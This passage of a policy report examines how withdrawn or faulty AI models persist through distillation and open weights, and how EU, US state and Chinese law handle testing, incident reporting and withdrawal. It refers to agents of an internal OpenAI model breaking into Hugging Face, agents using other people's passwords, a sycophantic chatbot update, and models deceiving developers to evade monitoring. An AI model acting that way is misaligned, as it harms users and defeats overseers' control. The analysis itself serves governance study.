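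The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, five weeks after Anthropic first released Fable 5, and Fable was available to the public for less than three of those weeks. That is too little time to build a large model from scratch, but it would be enough to collect millions of answers and use them in a final stage of training. The argument therefore does not rule out what the agencies allege.

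Outsiders can't settle the dispute because nobody has published the server logs or training data. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, account information and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It also says it traced some accounts to individual researchers. This is the kind of evidence one would expect, but only Anthropic and its partners have seen it. The US agencies' account contains at least one error. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been released by mid-2025.

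It is also unclear how much the Chinese developers gained. A US official describes industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November Reuters story in The Straits Times. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work consider it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

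#### What distillation means for a failed version

After a developer withdraws a failed version, outsiders can still train their own models on answers they have already collected from it. When Anthropic released a new model in early 2026, during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to the Reuters story, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a training set from only about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1. The Alibaba campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day, a rate that would collect 5,000 answers in less than three minutes. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days, which gave anyone who wanted its answers plenty of time to collect them.

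The copy may also be less safe than the original. The developer's filters stay on the developer's servers, and whoever trains the copy can leave refusals out of the training data. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that abilities may spread without the matching safety measures, and Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep its safeguards. Losing them is plausible but not inevitable, because a student model trained on Claude's answers could also learn some of its refusals. Hidden traits are less likely to transfer, since an outsider's model usually has a different base from the one it copies, but any student can learn bad behavior from answers that openly show it.

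#### Defences and their side effects

Developers look for and close accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests. This works poorly when the accounts are easy to replace. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Early evidence suggests that safeguards Anthropic later introduced cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. According to IBTimes UK, The Information reported in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had then relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra. None of the companies had confirmed this. If the report is right, Anthropic's safeguards shifted some of the distillation to a competitor's model.

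The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. This could harm customers whom the developer wrongly suspects. For example, a hospital that sends thousands of similar questions about patients' records may look like a distiller and receive worse answers without knowing it.

### Measures before and after publication

#### Testing a worst case

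A developer that publishes a model's weights can't add a filter after release if its safety tests missed something. It therefore has to test what other people could turn the model into, as well as the model itself.

In 2025, OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. On 11 July, Sam Altman delayed the release for a second time to allow more safety tests, explaining that the company could not pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker might. Even these copies did not reach OpenAI's High threshold in either area, and they did worse than o3, one of its hosted models. In biology, they were slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

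The delay lasted less than four weeks, which is short compared with how long people can use the file. But the result shows only what OpenAI's own staff could achieve with 2025 methods, and others may find better ones. The comparison with existing open models can also mislead, because if every developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can correctly claim to have added little while the total danger keeps growing.

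#### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own servers first, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nothing goes wrong. During the first stage, the developer can still withdraw the model if users find a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy. In 2019 OpenAI published larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over about nine months, watching for misuse in between.

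The LLaMA leak shows that a single recipient can turn a limited release into a public one. A hosted trial also gives little evidence of what people will do once they can retrain the model and run it without filters.

#### Licences and takedown requests

A licence can forbid certain uses and could also require users to stop running a version after the developer announces a serious fault. OctoAI, an identifiable company with customers to protect, would probably have complied with such a clause. The clause would do little to stop an anonymous uploader or a criminal.

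Terms of use offer similarly limited protection against distillation. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance suggests that American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

Takedown requests can remove many of the copies that are easiest to find. A website can use hashes to block identical files automatically, but to detect altered copies it needs the methods described earlier for recognising related models. Takedown requests also depend on the website's willingness to act, as the partial removals at Hugging Face show.

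#### Training that resists modification

Safety training is often easy to undo once someone has the weights, so researchers are trying to make models whose safeguards survive further training. In August 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported one of the strongest results so far. They removed texts relevant to biological threats from the pretraining data so that their models never learned the dangerous material. The models, which had 6.9 billion weights, substantially resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such texts. Filtering the data worked more than ten times better than earlier methods applied after pretraining, and it didn't make the models worse at unrelated subjects.

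The researchers found that filtering alone was not enough and recommended combining it with other defences. Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialised biology without much effect on an office assistant, but the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it. Filtering facts also does not correct bad tendencies, such as an agent's habit of using other people's passwords. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei said that research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio was promising for the safety of open weights, but he gave no results.

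A developer should treat resistance to modification as a safeguard that makes an attacker's work harder. It is not yet strong enough to justify publishing a model that would be dangerous without it.

### The argument over open weights

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open weights. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models. Anthropic was not among them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The US government also backed open weights that week, while accusing Moonshot of copying Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

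The signatories accept that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that closed models are also dangerous because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect and a few companies become single points of failure. They say open weights let many more people look for faults and develop safeguards, and let defenders use models as capable as the attackers'.

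Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

Critics pointed to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* notes that the incident did not involve open weights, since the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's own models. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) adds that an open Chinese model helped Hugging Face defend itself. The incident is a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe, but it is weak evidence about biological risks,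 because a company can repair its computers in days, while vaccinating a population takes longer.

Publishing a model's weights allows useful outside scrutiny. Outsiders could check commercial Llama services against the original model, as described earlier, only because Meta had published the weights. But scrutiny helps less with repairing faults than with finding them. A developer can correct a hosted model for everyone, whereas with open weights it can publish a corrected version but each user has to choose to switch. Those who want the faulty behaviour will keep the old version.

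When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers had to do without both models for more than two weeks. A business running downloaded weights would have avoided that interruption, but it could also keep running a model that the developer had withdrawn because of a dangerous fault.

The two sides disagree most about when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Waiting for harm is reasonable with a chatbot that flatters people, because the damage from the remaining copies is limited. With a model that could help start a pandemic, the first demonstrated harm could be the pandemic itself, and the weights would still be available afterwards. Amodei acknowledges a practical difficulty with his proposal, which is that testing would have to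 be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

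## What laws and government agreements require

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to assess severe risks and disclose some of the results. None of the three state laws forbids releasing a model because it failed a safety test. Only the EU's AI Act explicitly lets an authority have a model withdrawn.

| | EU | California | New York and Illinois |
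|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer test? | Yes | Yes, by its own methods | Yes, by its own methods; Illinois adds a yearly audit |
| Must it report a failure? | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Critical incidents, within 15 days | Critical incidents, within 72 hours |
| Must it withhold a failed version? | Until the risk is acceptable, if it signed the Code | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it |
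| Can an authority order withdrawal? | Yes | No | No |

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its duties to publish a safety framework and commission audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Which models the laws cover

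The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so pretraining and mid-training the largest K2 model took at most about

6 × 375 billion weights × 17 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

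This model is therefore probably outside the state laws, even though anyone can download it. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the states'. The EU presumes that a model that reaches it poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties.

When the states count the computing used to train a model, they include any further training that a developer adds to an earlier model. A coding agent made from a frontier base model is therefore also a frontier model. But if a company trains a small model from scratch on that agent's answers, the definition does not mention the computing used to make the agent. The small model could inherit a fault from the agent and still fall outside the law.

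### Whether a developer must test

New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. The law does not specify any tests or set a pass mark.

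Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The developer sets the criteria for a substantial modification in its own framework. The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would probably not require a developer to test whether an update made its chatbot more sycophantic, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did.

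Illinois's law largely follows those of California and New York but adds a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars audit fees that depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

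The audit checks whether the company complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. It doesn't certify that a model is safe. If the framework relies on a weak test, a company could run the test as promised and pass the audit with a dangerous model.

The EU's requirements are more detailed for companies that signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. These companies run quick evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they define by measures such as the computing used so far or the number of people with access. They must also carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market. They can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, so they must judge whether results from one checkpoint hold for the next.

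Signing the Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in another way.

### Whether a developer must report a failure

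A failed test is not by itself a reportable incident in any of the three states. Under New York's law, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

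The last kind excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. California and Illinois use the same definitions.

These definitions leave out some of the most serious events. If a criminal group stole the weights of a failed version, the first definition would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt, and by then the group might have made many copies. The EU's Code is stricter and requires companies that signed it to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

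The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. Nobody is known to have been injured, so the deception clause is probably the only one that could apply. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI, whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke deception, and how much the incident increased the risk of a catastrophe.

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a company could file its own report if an agent broke into its systems.

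Illinois also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and monthly updates on the investigation. California has similar protections. These protections could matter for failed versions because outsiders may otherwise never learn that such a version exists.

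### Whether a developer must withhold a failed version

The original RAISE Act would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". New York removed this ban and a requirement for yearly audits before the law took effect, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The ban had a real weakness, because a developer could not have known in advance how much risk a court would consider unreasonable. But it would have given the state a standard that did not depend on each company's promises. Under the final law, releasing a failed version is a violation only if the developer's own framework prohibited it.

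If OpenAI released a model rated High under its own framework without any safeguards, New York's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The case would be much weaker if OpenAI had some safeguards and its chief executive judged them sufficient. Vague terms in company frameworks therefore make the law harder to enforce.

This approach gives developers a reason to promise less, because stricter rules are easier to violate. A developer can also change its framework without advance notice, provided it publishes any material change and the reasons within 30 days. A company could apparently weaken a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and explain the change afterwards. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would reduce this problem by having a state office set minimum standards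 for frameworks by July 2028.

Companies that signed the EU's Code must decide whether to continue developing, releasing or using a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). If the risks are unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. The Code also lists withholding, restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model among the possible responses.

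The Code has some of the same weakness as the state laws because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. However, companies must justify their criteria and give an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, so the office can challenge a weak standard before a model causes harm. The Code sets no fixed limit on how many times a developer can repair and reassess a model, so a developer could keep retesting until a version passes.

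Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Grok's image editing in early 2026 prompted a European Commission investigation of X under a different law. A similar tool launched today could also face the new ban.

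### Whether an authority can order withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps. The AI Office can first demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. Finally, it can require safeguards or the model's withdrawal. Before requiring either, it may start a formal dialogue with the company and make any promises the company offers to reduce a systemic risk legally binding.

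The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. A $1 million fine for a first violation in New York would be about 0.01% of that company's turnover, so the EU's fine is much more likely to affect a decision about a profitable model.

The Commission does not appear to have ordered a withdrawal yet. It says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Staffing may also limit what it can do. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed adding 38 more staff.

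New York, California and Illinois give their authorities no comparable power. New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but neither law lets officials reject a statement because the model is unsafe. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

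The US federal government has no dedicated power to withdraw unsafe models, but its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026. A court could also order a company to stop offering a model, as Florida has requested in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. If a provider finds that its service generates illegal content, it must stop the content, correct the model, for example by retraining it, and report to the authorities, who can suspend the service in serious cases. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to a failed version that stays inside a company. They mainly regulate model output, including political content, and might not cover an agent that exceeds its permissions without producing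 illegal content.

### Models used only inside the company

Under the state laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. Internal use doesn't count, nor does giving the model to outsiders mainly for evaluation. A developer can therefore use a failed version internally without publishing a report on it.

Some rules also apply to models used internally. In New York, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally. The law does not define "extensively". Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois has similar rules.

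OpenAI could argue that its July model was not used extensively, because only a few staff used it. Yet the model's agents worked for long periods and caused more damage than many models with thousands of users. A definition of extensive use based on a model's access to tools, credentials and networks would fit this risk better than one based on its number of users.

The EU's position on models used only inside a company is also unclear. Internal use ordinarily doesn't count as placing a model on the market, as long as it isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). But the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU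 AI Act* explains. A developer could therefore describe an internal research model as a prototype for as long as the model is never sold.

The Code reduces this gap for companies that signed it because its rules on acceptable risk also cover development and use. These companies must take account of incidents and near misses involving similar models, so OpenAI would have to consider what the July model did when assessing the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same breach.

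### Storage, tracking and destruction

The Code comes closest to requiring a developer to track a failed version. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights. Companies must also prevent unauthorised copying of the weights to devices they do not manage, and protect them in storage and transit.

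This registry would have helped OpenAI in July, when responders took days to find a remaining checkpoint, but its purpose is to prevent theft. A company could list the drive that holds the failed coding agent Coder without recording that it had failed, or that the customer-service model Helpdesk was derived from it. Staff would know where to find Coder's weights but not which other models to test.

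New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or their own staff. These rules should cover most failed versions. It is less clear whether "unreleased" includes a version that the developer sold through an API and later withdrew, because customers used it but its weights never left the company.

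None of these laws specifically requires a developer to delete a failed version, keep it for investigators, or get approval before running it again. Their rules on documents are more precise. New York requires a developer that redacts a safety document to keep the full text for five years, but does not specifically require it to keep the model the document describes. If a model were withdrawn from the EU market, the company would not automatically have to destroy the weights or stop using them in research.

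Under the US laws, a developer could make quarantine rules binding by writing them into its own framework. Breaking them would then be a violation, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could check compliance. Developers have an incentive to promise less, so they are unlikely to do this unless a regulator requires it.

### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

The federal government relies mainly on cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, made testing agreements with developers in May 2026, and the administration has a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. CAISI does not license models, so a bad test result would not legally prevent a release.

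On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* uses another name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

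1. Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. Have an internal team check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee this work and receive the reports.

The first layer includes training, so it covers models that a company never intends to release. The commitment is clearer on this point than the state laws, which depend on whether internal use is extensive. The committee could also help connect warnings from different teams, which OpenAI failed to do before the July breach.

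The agreement leaves almost everything else to the companies. Its published wording, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets no capability thresholds, required tests or deadlines. Companies promise to ensure that problems "are remediated", which could mean retraining a model, adding a filter or locking the weights away. The agreement does not prohibit releasing a model while the repair is under way. The auditors report to the board's committee and have no stated duty to inform the government or the public.

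Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the administration announced no way to enforce it. The text says it may later make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump still opposes federal legislation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks.

Liability already has some effect. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The risk of paying damages gives a company a reason to keep a failed version locked up. Liability works best for harms the company could afford to compensate. A company that helped cause a pandemic could pay for at most a tiny part of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would probably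 not be enough of a deterrent.

### A power to block or reverse releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the US government regulate advanced models somewhat like aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to undergo outside tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risks unacceptable. Either a public agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could run the tests.

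Anthropic previously supported laws that mainly required disclosure, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Amodei argues that this was right while the risks were uncertain, because binding rules might then have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills now justify binding rules.

#### Whether regulators would be competent

Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated technology. The pace of releases would be another difficulty, since OpenAI released six models in the eleven weeks from 3 September 2026. A regulator would also have to decide which later updates needed new tests. The model behind an alias such as "chat-latest" can change every month, whereas an aircraft design changes slowly after certification.

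In his essay, Amodei complains that drug regulators typically take seven to eight years to approve a treatment, and he expects AI to overload them with new treatments. An AI regulator could have the same problem with models. A fixed deadline for decisions would help, but the regulator would need enough staff to review the models rather than simply approve them.

There is also evidence that government testers can do this work. Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra's attacks in simulated exercises, but it published the result 25 days after the release, when it could only use persuasion. A government with a power like the one Amodei proposes could have asked OpenAI to explain the result before customers received the model.

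#### Whether it would protect large companies

Mandatory tests favour companies that can easily pay for them. If, for example, testing and the related paperwork cost $20 million per model, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on each model, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. As a large company, Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

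A high compute threshold would exempt most small developers, and anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it. Delay could be a bigger burden than the fee. A new company with one product can't earn anything during the wait, while OpenAI could keep selling the original Astra after it dropped 6.1. The government could reduce this disadvantage by paying for the tests and applying the same deadline to everyone.

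Large companies could also use political connections to get better treatment. Amodei wants the power limited to the four risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June export controls show why these safeguards matter, since the government's letter included no specific details of its security concern. Such decisions would be easier to challenge if the government had to publish its reasons and companies could appeal quickly to a court.

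#### Competition with China

If the US blocked an American model, Chinese developers could keep working on theirs, and customers might switch to Chinese models. The harm depends greatly on how long the delay lasts. OpenAI remained a leading developer despite Astra's short delay, but a year-long review would be far more damaging.

Blocking a release need not stop research, because the developer could keep improving the model internally. It might also slow any competitors who distil American models, because they could not collect a blocked model's answers. But the companies and agencies that defend American networks could not use the model either. Giving vetted defenders access, as with Mythos Preview, would reduce that problem.

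#### What the power would not cover

A power to block releases would not have prevented the July breach, because the main model involved was never meant for release. Amodei's proposal includes security standards for weights and prompt reporting of incidents, which would help with internal models, but its power to block models applies to deployment. To cover the July model, a law would also have to let the regulator stop dangerous internal runs. Soares reports that US lawmakers responded to the breach by proposing a "kill switch", which would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models when facing severe risks.

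That would be useful for hosted and internal models. With open weights, an order to reverse a release would come too late for the copies people had already downloaded, so the regulator would have to decide before publication.
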